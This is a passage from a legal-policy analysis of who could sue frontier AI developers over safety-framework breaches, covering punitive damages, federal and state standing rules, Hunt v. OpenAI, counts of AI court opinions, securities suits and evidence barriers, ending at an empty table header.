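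Under the formula, Hugging Face could win a large award even if the probability of disaster was small. If a jury decided that the way OpenAI ran the test carried a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the punitive damages would be $100 million. That might persuade a reluctant company to sue. The formula would not help LASST, which seeks an injunction and so has no damages for a court to increase.

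Weil accepts that current law is an obstacle to punitive damages. Courts generally award them only for malice or recklessness, which he thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove in AI cases. The Hugging Face breach may be an exception, since a lawyer could argue that continuing the test after the June alert was reckless. Courts are also reluctant to approve punitive damages many times larger than the ordinary damages, and in the clinical-trial example they are 200 times larger. Weil argues that state courts or legislators could relax these rules.

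Estimating catastrophic risk is a more basic difficulty. Nobody has a reliable method for telling a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe from a 0.02 per cent chance, but in Weil's example the difference is worth $1.8 billion. He replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury will know more than a regulator because it will have seen how the system failed. This is a fair defence of using such estimates, but two juries could still look at the same evidence and reach figures that differ by a factor of ten.

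Landes and Posner observed that a victim who expects full compensation has no reason to prevent an accident that is the other side's fault, which suggests that one who expects $20 million for a $100,000 injury has some reason to welcome it. Lawyers would also be tempted to present ordinary software failures as narrowly avoided disasters.

A legislature could give most of the punitive damages to the state, but this would give plaintiffs and developers a reason to settle privately. Landes and Posner pointed out that when an enforcer receives less than the offender pays, both gain from a private deal. If the state took 90 per cent of the punitive damages in the clinical-trial case, the developer would owe $2.01 billion and the participants would receive $210 million. Any settlement between those figures would be better for both sides than the verdict, and the state would get nothing unless it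 could also claim a share of settlements.

Developers might also work hard to eliminate the small accidents that lead to punitive damages without doing much about catastrophic risk, as Weil conceded in an online discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He would therefore make developers pay most for accidents whose prevention would also have made a catastrophe less likely. That is sensible, but the jury would have to estimate how closely the accident and the catastrophic risk are connected, which is another uncertain quantity.

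The proposal also depends on near-misses occurring. Weil acknowledges that if developers expect few warning accidents before a catastrophe, the threat of punitive damages will not make them careful enough. By February 2026 he was presenting punitive damages alongside strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). Insurance would at least put a price on the risk before anyone was hurt, but the insurer, not a plaintiff, would examine the developer's safety work.

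Punitive damages would therefore direct some victims' suits at catastrophic risk more effectively than a flat sum for each violation would. But they would not help when a developer skips a biological-weapons test and, by luck, no one is hurt. Without a victim, there is no injury claim to which a court could add punitive damages. The only private plaintiff with a reason to sue would be an organisation that wants the test done, and it would first have to persuade a court that it has standing.

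## Court rulings: which plaintiffs would have standing

In federal court, the standing requirement comes from Article III of the US Constitution, which lets judges decide only "Cases" and "Controversies". The Supreme Court reads this to mean that a plaintiff must have a personal stake in the dispute. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), it quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's summary of what a plaintiff must be able to answer: "What's it to you?" A nonprofit suing to make a developer run a promised biological-weapons test must show its own stake before a federal judge will consider whether the developer broke that promise. State courts follow their own rules, which are often looser, so a plaintiff who lacks standing in federal court may have it in a state court.

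### The federal test

The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A plaintiff must show:

- an injury that is concrete, personal, and either actual or imminent;
- a causal link between the injury and the defendant's conduct;
- a likelihood that winning the case would remedy the injury, which lawyers call redressability.

The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult federal wildlife officials before funding a project that might harm a listed species. The Interior Department had decided that this did not apply to projects abroad. Defenders of Wildlife sued, relying on two members who had visited project sites in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return to see the wildlife, but had set no dates. The Court held that "some day" intentions do not amount to an imminent injury. It also held that a professional interest in a species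 is not enough, because every elephant keeper at the Bronx Zoo could then sue over a dam in Sri Lanka. An AI safety researcher worried about a skipped test is in much the same position as the elephant keeper.

The Act's citizen-suit section let "any person" sue to stop a violation, but it did not give the plaintiffs standing. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, the Court held that Congress could not create a general right to sue an agency for breaking the law, because the Constitution makes the president responsible for enforcing it.

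*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) shows why citizen suits survived nonetheless. Laidlaw's waste plant in South Carolina exceeded the mercury limit in its river discharge permit 489 times. The trial judge found no proof that this had harmed the river. The Supreme Court still allowed environmental groups to sue because some of their members lived nearby and avoided fishing, swimming or picnicking there out of reasonable concern about the discharges. It also accepted that a penalty paid to the government would help those members by deterring Laidlaw from violating its permit again.

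Under *Laidlaw*, a small injury can be enough for standing, but someone must still be injured. An environmental group can usually find a member who uses the affected river. It is much harder to identify who is injured when an AI developer skips a test for biological-weapons risks.

### Why Congress cannot simply grant standing

*TransUnion* ruled out the most obvious solution, which is for the legislature to declare that a breach is itself an injury and set statutory damages for it.

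TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, sold businesses a service that checked customers against a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people. When one of them, Sergio Ramirez, tried to buy a Nissan, the salesman told him he was on a "terrorist list". The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy and lets consumers recover $100 to $1,000 each for a wilful breach. A jury awarded a class of 8,185 people more than $60 million, which the appeal court reduced to about $40 million.

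The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only 1,853 of them had standing on the accuracy claim, because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 people, more than three-quarters of the class, had the same false alert in their files, but no business had seen it during the period covered by the case. Congress had given them a legal right and a fixed sum for its violation, but the majority held that neither amounts to an injury: "No concrete harm, no standing." A plaintiff needs physical or financial harm, or something closely related to a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised, such as damage to reputation. A risk of future harm can support an injunction if it is imminent and substantial, but it cannot support damages by itself.

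A million-user class action over a late transparency report would probably fail in federal court. Nearly all the users would lack standing for the same reason as 6,332 of the class members in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, who had not shown concrete harm. This would be true even if a state law created the claim, because Article III's standing requirement applies to state-law claims in federal court too.

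OpenAI has already won a case on this reasoning. Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media Inc. v. OpenAI Inc* (2024) reports that two news publishers alleged OpenAI had violated a federal statute by removing authors' names and other copyright information from their articles before training ChatGPT. They sought damages, and an injunction because ChatGPT might reproduce the articles later. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that removing the information without distributing the articles was not a concrete injury, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Raw Story Copyright, Training Lawsuit, for Now* (2024). The point is not completely settled, since Raw Story later asked to amend its complaint, arguing that the same court had upheld similar claims.

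Congress has one established way around the problem in the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue over fraud against the government and keep a share of the recovery. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court treated this as a partial transfer of the government's claim, so the government's injury was enough for standing. A frontier AI statute could copy the design, although the argument for standing would be weaker where a breach had cost the government nothing.

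### Hunt v. OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate, has already filed a suit similar to one a safety nonprofit might bring. He had spent two years working with Hawaii legislators on bills to create an Office of AI Safety and to require precautions before harm occurred, but the bills failed early. In May 2025 he sued OpenAI in federal court in Honolulu, representing himself, and asked the judge to keep the company's products out of Hawaii until it adopted comprehensive safety measures.

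Hunt described this as a pause and not a ban in *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an essay for Scientific American. He wanted OpenAI to restore its commitment to spend 20 per cent of its resources on alignment and safety research, and to follow the safety approach in its publication *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. He argued he was only holding the company to standards it had publicly endorsed. The case therefore resembles a claim for breach of a safety framework, although Hunt brought it before any state had made frameworks binding.

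Without such a statute, Hunt brought five claims under state law: public nuisance, defective design, failure to warn, negligent design, and Hawaii's public trust doctrine, which protects natural resources. He argued mostly that AI might harm Hawaii by eliminating professional jobs, disrupting tourism, misrepresenting Hawaiian language and culture, and undermining elections. To show his own stake, he cited his expertise and years of advocacy. OpenAI replied that he had no sufficient injury and that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

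The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) on 17 September 2025. The judge quoted Hunt's allegations, emphasizing each "could", "may" and "potential", and found the harms too speculative to be "certainly impending". The harms were also too general, because Hunt had not shown that they would affect him differently from other residents. His expertise did not give him standing either. An appeals court had refused in 1988 to grant a plaintiff standing for his "computer expertise", and the Supreme Court had said more recently that federal courts do not exist to vindicate the values of "concerned bystanders".

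Hunt also failed on redress, because other companies could keep offering comparable models in Hawaii if OpenAI withdrew. He cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the government's inaction on climate change even though new rules might do little about global warming. The judge distinguished that case because Congress had authorised such challenges. A litigant with a statutory procedural right to protect a concrete interest does not have to meet all the normal standards for redress and immediacy, but Hunt had no such right.

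This part of the ruling matters most for a private right of action. If a statute required OpenAI to follow its framework and let Hunt sue over a breach, he could seek an order directly ending the breach, and he could argue that the harm need not be as imminent as courts usually require. But he would still need a concrete interest of his own. A hospital that had to rebuild its network after an AI agent broke into it might have such an interest if the agent's developer then skipped the promised cyber tests on its next model. A Hawaii resident with a well-founded fear of catastrophe probably would not have one.

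Hunt might also have done better in state court. He argued that Hawaii's courts recognise the stake of people with technical expertise and long involvement in a public issue, but the judge answered that anyone who sues in federal court must meet the stricter federal test. She permanently dismissed the public trust claim because the doctrine binds the state, not private companies. She gave him until 8 October to amend the other four claims because he could conceivably plead a real injury.

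The plaintiff filed an amended complaint and a new request for an injunction, and on 9 October the judge ordered OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). OpenAI answered that the allegations still concerned possible future harms, which an order against one company would not cure, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025). The legal press does not appear to have covered any later ruling.

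One decision against a self-represented plaintiff with a very broad complaint is limited evidence, but other judges have reacted similarly. The Hawaii ruling cites *Cousart v. OpenAI*, in which a California federal judge told the plaintiffs in 2024 that "they are in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". In *Thele v. Google*, decided in July 2026, users complained that Google had switched on its Gemini assistant in their email by default. According to Inside Class Actions, a blog on class-action law, the court dismissed allegations about what the assistant could have learned from their messages because the plaintiffs had to allege what it actually did.

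A large membership would not solve the problem either. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court let an environmental group challenge a rule that gave each person roughly a 1 in 200,000 lifetime chance of skin cancer. The group had nearly half a million members, so two or three of them could be expected to get cancer because of the rule. That approach is now in doubt, because the Supreme Court refused to rely on this kind of statistical reasoning in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009). It also depends on the members' risks being largely separate, as they are with cancer, so that somebody in a large group is almost certain to fall ill. A catastrophe would hurt either a great many people at once or nobody. If a skipped test creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic, the chance that it will hurt any member is at most 1 in 10,000, however many members the group has.

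### When an organisation spends money on the problem

Advocacy groups could also once argue that a defendant's conduct had injured them by forcing them to divert staff and money from their usual work. The argument goes back to *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), where a landlord had falsely told a Black tester that no apartments were available. The tester worked with a housing organisation that counselled people looking for homes, and the Supreme Court let the organisation sue because the landlord's lies had impaired that service.

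*FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) confined *Havens* to cases of that kind. Anti-abortion doctors and medical associations challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to make the abortion drug mifepristone easier to obtain. The associations had spent money on studies, petitions and public education rather than on other priorities. The Court unanimously held that a group "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and advocating against the conduct it opposes. It added that leaving nobody able to sue would be no reason to relax the rule.

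An AI safety nonprofit that hires researchers to examine a developer's framework, publishes a critique and briefs legislators has done almost exactly what the medical associations did. It would be in a stronger position if the breach damaged a service it already provided. For example, if it ran a public database comparing developers' test results and a developer published false ones, it would have a plausible *Havens* claim because the false results would make the database inaccurate. That claim depends on a misleading statement, so if the developer instead skipped a test and left the database accurate but incomplete, the nonprofit would need to argue that the law gave it a right to the missing information.

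### When the injury is missing information

*FEC v. Akins* (1998) supports that argument. A group of voters believed that the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a lobbying organisation, was a "political committee" that had to publish its donors and campaign spending. The Federal Election Commission disagreed, and the voters sued. The Supreme Court held that they had a concrete injury because they could not get information that would have helped them evaluate candidates and that, on their reading of the statute, the organisation had to disclose. They had standing even though millions of other voters lacked the same information.

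On its face, *Akins* gives disclosure duties a big advantage in federal court, but later rulings have removed much of it. Under *Akins*, someone who cannot read a transparency report lacks it today, so the injury is not speculative, and an order to publish cures it completely. Such a plaintiff would avoid Hunt's difficulties with imminence and redress.

*TransUnion* also addressed two claims about the format of the company's letters to consumers. The majority said that the plaintiffs had received the required information, only in the wrong format, and that an informational injury with no adverse effects does not satisfy Article III in any case. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) counted this among the decision's main restrictions. A plaintiff who did not receive a report now has to say what she would have done with it. A hospital deciding whether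 to adopt a model could probably give a good answer, as could a researcher who tests models for a living, but an ordinary user who would never have opened the report could not.

Standing also depends on why legislators required the disclosure. In 2017 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, sued because a presidential commission was collecting voter records without first publishing a privacy assessment. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., found no standing because Congress had required the assessments to protect the people whose data the government collected, and the group was not a voter. A developer could use the same argument about a missing risk assessment. If legislators required it mainly to make models safer, the plaintiff would have to show a stake in the danger, which is the issue in *Hunt*. Legislators could weaken the developer's argument by stating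 in the statute that they also want users, buyers and researchers to have the information.

Timing is the biggest problem for the easiest cases. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), a manufacturer had failed for years to file required reports on toxic chemicals, then filed them all after an environmental group warned that it would sue. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the penalties the group wanted for past breaches would have gone to the Treasury and done nothing for its members. Similarly, a developer warned of a suit can post its overdue report before the plaintiff reaches court, leaving nothing for a federal judge to order.

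Federal standing favours some disclosure claims over catastrophe claims, but fewer than *Akins* suggests. The strongest is one where a public document is still missing and a plaintiff who would use it asks only for its publication. Confidential incident reports and summaries of internal use do not qualify, because no outsider has a right to read them. A late report is the easiest breach to prove, but it may be one of the hardest to sue over in federal court.

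A customer who paid for a subscription because of a false safety claim has lost money, and federal courts readily accept financial loss as an injury. If the false claim was that the developer followed its framework, she may have standing to bring the framework breach to federal court as a consumer complaint.

### State courts

Article III does not limit state courts. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in his *TransUnion* dissent that the ruling might do companies little good, since consumers with no concrete harm could bring the same claims in state court.

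California's leading case on organisational standing is *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association, which represents doctors, objected to the insurer Aetna's policy of threatening doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association's staff spent at least 200 hours investigating the policy, advising doctors and contacting officials. The California Supreme Court held that this diverted staff time counted as the lost money or property required for a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. An organisation can rely on diverted staff time if it was responding to a threat to a genuine mission it already had, and if the time was not spent on the lawsuit or on preparing for it.

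The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument for federal courts a year later. The 2023 ruling explains why LASST, the group suing over the Hugging Face breach, has a better chance in San Francisco Superior Court than Hunt had in Honolulu. The last condition could be a problem for organisations whose main work is litigation, because defendants will say that everything they did was preparation for a lawsuit. Defendants may also ask California's courts to reconsider the ruling, which relied partly on older federal cases that the US Supreme Court has since narrowed.

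Illinois has gone further for individuals. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), an amusement park had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass without the written notice and consent that the state's biometric privacy law requires. That law lets "any person aggrieved" claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the violation of the boy's rights made him aggrieved, even if he suffered no other harm. It reasoned that making people wait for actual harm would defeat a law intended to prevent it. Biometric class actions became common in Illinois afterwards.

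*Rosenbach* would not automatically cover frontier AI. The boy's claim concerned his own thumbprint, but a missing safety report violates no particular person's rights, so a court might doubt that every user of the model is "aggrieved". State courts have also rejected some claims by uninjured plaintiffs. In *Limon v. Circle K Stores* (2022), a California appeal court rejected a job applicant's claim over a badly drafted background-check form because the form had not harmed him. The Illinois Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Fausett v. Walgreen* (2025), which concerned a receipt that showed too many digits of a card number. Both plaintiffs relied on the federal credit-reporting statute, which does not clearly let uninjured people sue in state court. A state legislature that wants uninjured people to enforce a frontier statute should therefore say so explicitly.

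New York is the most restrictive for plaintiffs of the three states with frontier AI laws. Its courts generally require plaintiffs to show an injury different from the public's, and its procedural code bars class actions for statutory penalties or minimum damages unless the statute expressly permits class actions. If legislators added damages of $1,000 per user to the RAISE Act without that permission, each user would have to sue separately in state court, so hardly anyone would sue there.

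### Each plaintiff in federal and state court

The table assumes that a state has amended its frontier statute to let any person sue over any breach without proving harm, and has expressly allowed class actions.

| Plaintiff | Federal court | State court |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety nonprofit, over a skipped test | Probably no standing | Probably standing |
| AI safety nonprofit, over a public report that is still missing | Possible, if it would use the report | Probably standing |
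| Civil rights group, over the same breaches | No better than a safety nonprofit | Probably standing |
| Users who lost nothing, over a late report | No standing for damages | Probably standing |
| Users who paid because of a false safety claim | Probably standing | Standing |
| Business that an AI agent has hacked | Standing, if it can link the breach to its loss | Standing |
| Rival developer | Standing, if it can trace lost sales to the breach | Probably standing |

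Civil rights groups have better standing to sue over their own priorities than over catastrophic risk. A group can ask testers to apply for jobs through a company's hiring software, or sue on behalf of members whom the software rejected. Under *Laidlaw*, an organisation can rely on the injury of any one member if the case fits its purpose. An AI safety group that consists of staff and donors has no members whose injuries it could rely on, and recruiting some would help only if one of them had suffered an injury more specific than exposure to a risk that everyone shares.

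For contingency-fee lawyers, the choice of court could decide whether a case is worth filing. They would file uninjured users' claims in state court, and a developer could not easily avoid that court by moving the case to federal court. A defendant that moves a case must show that the federal court has jurisdiction, including that the plaintiffs have standing. If it then argues that the users have no injury, the federal judge must normally send the case back instead of dismissing it. OpenAI would have faced the same difficulty if Hunt had filed in a Hawaii state court.

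Rivals would have the least trouble showing the kind of injury that standing requires, because a lost sale is a financial loss. They would still have to trace the lost sale to the breach. That would be easier for a rival that bid against a developer that made false safety claims, at least if the buyer had asked about safety.

If Congress created a private right of action, overrode the state statutes and sent every claim to federal court, people who had suffered no concrete harm could not bring most of these cases in any court. That would stop the class actions over late reports and nearly every nonprofit suit over a skipped test.

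## Counts of court opinions: who sues over AI now

Court records give a rough check on these predictions. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, July 2026), a University of Washington study of 559 written opinions from US federal courts, found that individuals and companies bring most disputes about AI. It found few nonprofits and no litigation over safety standards.

The team searched GovInfo, the federal government's public archive, for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and kept opinions where the search term appeared in the first ten pages. The last search, on 25 April 2026, produced 727 opinions. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute.

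The researchers developed their categories on five random batches of ten opinions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 model classified the rest. Two people then checked 50 of the model's classifications. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement), was 0.86 for the topic of the dispute and 0.94 for the parties and technology. These scores are high, but a random sample of 50 would contain only about one opinion from the smallest group of plaintiffs, so the check provides little evidence about errors in that group.

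### Who sues, and over what

In 217 of the opinions, AI was only a tool in the litigation, typically because someone had filed a document that a chatbot wrote. The plaintiff shares come from the other 342.

| Plaintiff | Opinions | Share | Main topics (an opinion can count under several) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, including class actions | 150 | 43.86% | Consumer protection (68), data protection (42), intellectual property (41), harmful conduct (34) |
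| Corporations | 138 | 40.35% | Intellectual property (81), consumer protection, including contract disputes (41) |
| Investors and shareholders | 23 | 6.73% | Securities fraud or misleading claims about AI (about 14) |
| Government bodies | 21 | 6.14% | Consumer protection, including securities fraud (9) |
| All others, including nonprofits | 10 | 2.92% | No breakdown |

Class actions account for 37 of the 150 opinions with individual plaintiffs. Of these, 25 involved consumer protection, 16 privacy and 9 torts such as negligence. Illinois's biometric privacy law, which sets fixed sums for each violation, comes up repeatedly. In one case under that law, a user alleged that the dating app Bumble had scanned faces to verify accounts without proper consent. The theory predicts that contingency-fee lawyers will bring this kind of claim.

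Companies mostly sue to protect their property. In 57 of the 135 opinions on intellectual property, both sides owned AI systems. Overjet, for example, accused VideaHealth, another maker of dental AI, of using confusingly similar branding. Rivals evidently sue each other over AI, but these disputes are about ownership, and a company that neglects a safety test doesn't take anything its rivals own.

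The plaintiffs in the last row's ten opinions include schools, honour societies and religious organisations as well as nonprofits, so advocacy groups account for less than 2.92 per cent. One advocacy group in the study, the League of Women Voters of New Hampshire, sued over robocalls that used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice, relying on a federal statute about unwanted calls. Only 22 opinions concern discrimination and civil rights, where civil rights groups would most naturally sue, and several of those are about hiring software.

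### Why safety cases are missing

The researchers started from law professor Ryan Calo's list of AI policy problems, which includes "Safety and Certification". They found no litigation in that category and dropped it, noting that courts are not equipped to issue general safety certificates for AI.

This finding is weaker than it sounds because the final list of topics had no safety category, so GPT-5 would have put any safety case under another heading. Tamlyn Hunt, for example, wanted safety measures from OpenAI but pleaded nuisance and defective design, so the ruling in his case, if the search found it, probably went under "Harmful Conduct". Still, one researcher had read all 727 opinions and would probably have noticed a group of such cases.

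The team also compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms and near misses, as it stood on 16 March 2026. The largest mismatches were:

- **Safety failures:** 261 incidents, or 26.42 per cent, came under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", which has no clear counterpart among the court topics.
- **Discrimination:** 147 incidents, or 14.88 per cent, involved unfair treatment or unequal performance across groups, compared with 6.4 per cent of the 342 opinions.
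- **Intellectual property:** this was the largest topic among the 342 opinions, but the closest incident category contained only two incidents.

Some of the gap comes from labelling. The two sets of categories don't correspond exactly, and one person matched them. An injury caused by a faulty AI system, for example, may be classed as a safety failure in the database and a negligence claim in court. The safety category also mixes ordinary malfunctions with dangerous behaviour, so not all 261 incidents are warnings of catastrophe.

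Yu and Hutson conclude that which AI cases reach federal court depends more on which harms existing law recognises than on where AI causes harm. Negligence claims normally require actual harm, so near misses rarely lead to a case. Plaintiffs also prefer to sue over data collection, disclosures and marketing, because these offer clearer legal claims or statutory damages. That preference fits the prediction that private plaintiffs would favour disclosure duties.

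Even a plaintiff who was harmed may never get a ruling on what the AI did. In *Force v. Facebook*, victims of terrorist attacks argued that Facebook's algorithms had promoted content linked to the attackers. An appeals court held that federal law barred the claims because it protects platforms from liability for their users' content. The court did not decide whether the algorithms had caused any harm.

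The conclusion is plausible, but a count of opinions cannot prove it because the count leaves out cases that people considered and never filed. If the conclusion is right, the plaintiffs may be missing because they had no claim to bring. When the search ended, California's was the only frontier AI law in force, and it gave nonprofits no right to sue over a safety framework. Nonprofits would therefore be nearly absent from the count whether or not they wanted to enforce those duties.

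Biometric privacy cases suggest what happens when a legislature creates a right to sue. Of the 25 opinions about biometric technology, 23 involved privacy, and many of the claims relied on Illinois's biometric privacy law. The plaintiffs were largely individuals and classes, so the cases are better evidence that fixed damages attract class action lawyers than that they attract nonprofits.

### What the count leaves out

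Opinions are a selective record of lawsuits, because a hard-fought case can produce several and one that settles early may produce none. The count also omits state courts, where the non-profit LASST sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and families have filed many of the suits that blame chatbots for deaths. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports a suit filed in November 2026, too late for the count in any case, in which four advocacy groups asked a San Francisco court to stop five leading companies from developing or deploying new models.

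Yu and Hutson acknowledge that their search terms may also have missed cases about an "algorithm" or an "automated decision system". Those words are common in older disputes over hiring, lending and welfare software, so the study may undercount discrimination claims in particular.

The study records the named plaintiff, not the person who chose or paid for the case, which is a more basic problem for predicting who would use a new right. If a civil rights organisation represents a rejected job applicant, the case counts under individuals. So does a class action that a law firm planned before it had a client. The 43.86 per cent for individuals therefore combines impact litigation, contingency-fee cases and cases brought by people representing themselves.

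### Investors and safety statements

Federal securities law already gives shareholders a private right to sue a company over a false statement about AI. They can recover losses if the statement mattered to investors, the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and the share price fell when the truth came out.

Investors are using this right more often. *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (Shah, Riper and Nasta, 2026) identified 51 such suits filed from 2020 to 2025, including a record 16 in 2025. *Securities Class Action Filings 2026 Midyear Assessment* (Cornerstone Research, 2026) counted 15 more in the first half of 2026. Yu and Hutson found just 23 court opinions in investor suits across two decades of records, which shows that a count of opinions can miss many suits.

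Few of these suits concern safety. In 33 of the 51, investors alleged "AI washing", meaning that the company had exaggerated what its AI could do or how much the AI earned. Another theme, in 18 cases, was hidden risks or limitations, often commercial ones such as a troubled product launch. Only six cases concerned failures of the AI itself, including a security scanner that missed certain weapons. A January 2026 suit against CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, was also about money. The D&O Diary's *AI Infrastructure Company Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026) describes a complaint about delays to data centres.

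The closest precedent for a suit over a safety framework involves self-driving cars. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Investors sued both companies over their statements about the technology and the accident, and in March 2025 a federal judge let key claims proceed. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) draws two lessons from the ruling.

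The first lesson is that technical terms are easier to sue over than general ones. The judge rejected the claim about "fully driverless" cars because investors would have understood the phrase to mean only that no safety driver was on board. But an industry standard defines "Level 4 autonomy", so the judge could test whether statements using that term were true. The second lesson is that reports to regulators can serve as evidence about a company's public statements. Cruise had publicly suggested that the car stopped on impact, while reporting rules required it to describe what had actually happened. The judge used the regulatory record to assess whether the public statements were false and whether the company knew it.

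Published safety frameworks could give shareholders similar material for lawsuits. If a listed developer states in a transparency report that it ran every biological-weapons test in its framework, but it skipped one, the test records would disprove that specific claim about the past. The framework's promise to run the test is harder to sue over, because breaking a promise is not fraud unless the company never meant to keep it or later claimed to have kept it. A statement that the company "takes safety seriously" is probably too vague to support any claim.

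But the share price also has to fall. Investors may not care about a skipped test, and some may be pleased that the model came out sooner. A shareholder suit would probably follow an accident or a leak that frightened the market. The company would then pay investors for their losses without having to run the test. No shareholder suit over a frontier developer's safety framework appears to have been reported by early December 2026, although California's duty to publish such a framework is less than a year old.

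Few lawyers would try a difficult new theory given the early results. Shah and colleagues cite an analysis of nine rulings from 2023 to mid-2025, and judges dismissed at least part of the case in every one. The median of eight settlements was about $4 million, compared with nearly $13 million for securities class actions generally. At a 25 per cent fee, lawyers would earn $1 million from a $4 million settlement, which only covers the assumed cost of the late-report case in the worked example. One settlement, $189 million from the self-driving truck company TuSimple, made up more than 70 per cent of the total. Lawyers therefore have reason to look for the largest falls in share prices.

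Companies can also protect themselves by warning investors, who could then hardly claim that they weren't told of the danger. Anthropic's filing for its planned public share offering contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. It warns that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The warning would protect the company less if it already knew of a specific serious incident and described the risk as hypothetical. Cornerstone Research explains that in May 2026 a federal appeals court made a similar distinction, between risks that everyone in an industry faces and more specific events, in a case against the clothing retailer Gap.

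Shareholders might even sue because a developer was too careful. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing plays down both the danger and how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. If the company later delayed a profitable model to make it safer, an investor could allege that it had hidden its willingness to do so. Securities law protects investors from being misled about the value of their shares, and safety can raise or lower that value.

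A successful private right of action could indirectly lead more shareholders to sue. In November 2026, a shareholder sued on Alphabet's behalf, accusing its board of ignoring warnings about how the company trains its AI. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes the alleged damage as a costly wave of copyright and biometric lawsuits. Shareholders might bring similar suits if litigation over safety frameworks became expensive for a company.

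Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, advise companies to use plain, non-technical language in public statements and to check for words such as "all" and "every". This advice gives developers another reason to keep their promises vague.

### Plaintiffs who cannot prove their claims

Some people have a valid claim but cannot get the evidence for it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, May 2026) examines disputes over access to AI and other automated systems. It describes a catch-22 in which a court may refuse to order a company to open its system until the other side explains what it expects to find, which the other side cannot do without seeing the system.

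Their clearest example is TrueAllele, software that prosecutors use to interpret DNA evidence. Courts declined to order disclosure of its source code in 21 of the 24 proceedings where this was in dispute. In a 2015 case, a California appeals court thought published articles and patents described the method well enough. A New Jersey court disagreed in 2021, partly because the software's developer had written six of the seven validation studies. An earlier case also helped the defence. A court had ordered the release of a similar program's code, and an audit had found a design choice, not apparent from the documentation, that could overstate the likelihood of guilt.

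Frontier developers write most of the published evidence about their own models' safety. A plaintiff who suspects that a dangerous-capability test was badly run may need the model, the test records, an expert and a lot of computing power to check it. The developer may also have changed or withdrawn the model by then. A safety nonprofit with technical staff would manage this better than most law firms, but would still need a court order to get access.

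The TrueAllele figures probably exaggerate the difficulty for someone suing a developer directly. They come largely from criminal cases in which the defendant wanted code from a company that was not a party, and courts give such companies more protection than they give parties. Cen and colleagues did not estimate how many plaintiffs fail for lack of evidence, but they found that cases often settled when courts compelled disclosure and clear flaws emerged. Some of the strongest claims may therefore never produce a final ruling.

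A private right of action could make some evidence easier to get. Cen and colleagues propose that courts start from the legal claim when deciding what access a party needs. If a statute let a nonprofit sue over a skipped test, the records of that test would be relevant, and the nonprofit might not need access to the model. It would still need enough evidence to file a credible complaint before it could demand those records.

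## Case record: injured users and contingency-fee lawyers

Since 2024, families who blame a chatbot for a death, and users who survived, have filed a growing number of suits against Character.AI and OpenAI. The families often start with better evidence than other people who sue over AI, because the conversations are still in the victim's account. The suits seek compensation for injuries, not enforcement of a safety framework. But many plaintiffs accuse a developer of rushing safety tests or overruling its own staff, so the cases show when contingency-fee lawyers take an interest in how a developer manages risk.

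### The main cases

Megan Garcia of Florida brought the first wrongful-death case against an AI chatbot company in autumn 2024, according to Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety*. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had talked for months to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character before he died by suicide, as Tian wrote in *Teen Suicides, Deepfake Nudes Raise Questions About California's New AI Law* (2026). She sued Character.AI's operator, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

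| Case | Who sued | Lawyers | Main claims | Relief sought | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
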